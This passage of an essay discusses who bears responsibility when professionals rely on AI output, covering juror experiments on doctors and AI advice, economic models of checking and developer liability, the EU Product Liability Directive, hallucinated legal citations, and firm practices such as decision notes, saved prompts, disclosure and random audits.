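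A professional is in a "moral crumple zone" if they are blamed for an AI system's error but lacked the time, information or authority to reject its output. The lawyers in *Mata* are a poor example, because they could have looked up the cases ChatGPT gave them. Trials of automation bias suggest that a hospital doctor with seconds to read an AI report is a better one, especially if management has set the number of patients on the assumption that doctors will rely on the report.

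Experiments with potential jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's advice can also be legally risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed the recommendation than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care.

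In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge a radiologist who misses something. In a case about bleeding in the brain, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. If an AI system had also missed the bleed, the figure was about 50%, not significantly lower. If the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, the figure rose to about 73%, but it was only around half when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

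These participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Still, the results suggest that doctors face more legal risk when they wrongly reject an AI's advice than when they wrongly follow it. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits could therefore accept the AI's doubtful findings, and patients would have needless follow-up scans. Evidence about the system's error rate might protect doctors who disagree with it for good reasons, which gives hospitals another reason to collect that evidence.

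Blame also improves checking only if checking is worth the effort to the person who has to do it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers continue to check because being sanctioned is worse for them than the work of verification. That is plausible for citations, since an opponent can easily expose a fake one. But a lawyer who doesn't check the quality of advice may never face a penalty, because the client may never find out. In science, where sanctions are rarer, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, of which editors and preprint sites caught only a fraction.

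In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it. In their illustration, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker redoes any task where a check reveals an AI error, so the success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × *c* × 0.75,

where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. The worker has to catch about 38% of them just to match unaided work. Catching 80% raises the success rate to 86%, while catching none leaves it at 65%. A worker who is bad at spotting errors may still prefer to delegate without checking, because it takes less effort and the employer bears much of the loss. In the model, a tiny difference in checking ability can separate a worker who checks carefully from one who does not check at all.

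An alternative is to make developers liable for AI errors. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who can invest in checking an AI's answer and a developer who can invest in making the AI more accurate. Making the expert liable encourages checking but removes the developer's reason to invest in accuracy. Expert liability can be the better rule only when it leads the expert to check and those checks matter a great deal. In the model, developer liability is better once the AI is accurate enough to need no checking.

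In the same model, better AI can make matters worse. An AI that is reliable with probability *ρ*, and otherwise answers a yes-or-no question at random, is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. Raising *ρ* from 0.6 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, but it cuts the number of errors a check could find by three quarters. Experts may then stop checking while it is still worthwhile for the client. The model covers wrong answers that cause identifiable harm, so it is of little use for advice that depends on a client's values.

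The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves some of the cost to developers. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software, including AI, will not have to prove the maker was at fault. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses. A misdiagnosed patient might have a claim against a developer, but a clinic could not use the directive to recover money lost through a bad contract.

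*Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* (Raworth, 2026) argues that a product can make proper checking slow or unrealistic, for instance by hiding the limits of its search behind a polished conclusion. Raworth co-founded a legal AI company, so the argument also promotes a way of designing products, but the point is sound because a lawyer can only check what the tool shows.

Lawyers with the least support may also bear the most risk. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, examined 114 cases in which lawyers had filed AI hallucinations and found that the cases overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners or small firms. Large firms may check better, or they may handle fewer of the cases in which such filings come to light. Williams argues that courts and bar associations leave the evaluation of AI to practitioners who have no means of doing it. In *Withers v. City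 of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification.

### Records that show judgement

A firm can ask its professionals to record how they reached a decision, as well as sign it. The clinics' lawyer could write a short note before opening the model's answer, such as "Twelve months' fees is too low; a leak could cost $3 million and insurance covers a third." If the lawyer later accepts the cap, a second note should give the reason. A colleague can then see how the model's answer changed the lawyer's view and whether the change was justified. The lawyer could still write a careless note, but it is hard to write one that mentions the insurance without having thought about the client.

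Links to sources make the factual part of the advice quicker to check. They work best when they lead to the exact passage and the tool lists what it searched. For example, a lawyer who sees that the search covered only federal cases will know to look at state cases too.

Saved prompts can reveal whether someone asked AI to assess a position or to support it. Bot Mutiny reports that in one English case, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The statement might have read as an ordinary expression of grief, but the prompt showed the officer's aim. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, though it left the offender's sentence unchanged. The officials who used ChatGPT to select humanities grants for cancellation also left a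 prompt that the judge could examine.

Williams reports that New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and staff as records, subject to audit and disclosure. Lawyers have more reason to hesitate before keeping theirs, because a prompt can contain a client's secrets or the lawyer's own doubts about the case. At least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as material prepared for trial. A firm that keeps prompts would need to decide who may read them and how long to keep them. It should also record the model's version, since a later version may answer differently.

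Disclosure is most useful when it is specific. "AI assisted in preparing this document" could mean that AI checked the spelling or wrote the whole argument. In a few paragraphs, McNall named the tool and described the task he gave it, the work he did himself and the check he made. American federal judges have weaker guidance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the interim suggestions of July 2025 advise users to consider whether to disclose AI use.

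Auditors can find omissions that an ordinary review misses if they work from the original papers rather than the finished advice. Suppose a firm reviews 400 contracts a year with AI, and a senior lawyer redoes 20 of them at random without seeing the first review. At four hours each, this takes 80 hours. If none of the 20 has a serious omission, the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious omissions is below about 14%, because a rate of 14% would still produce a clean sample about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The firm could get more from the same 80 hours by choosing more of the contracts where a mistake would be expensive. It could also occasionally put a wrong figure into an AI summary to test whether the responsible lawyer corrects it before the advice goes out.
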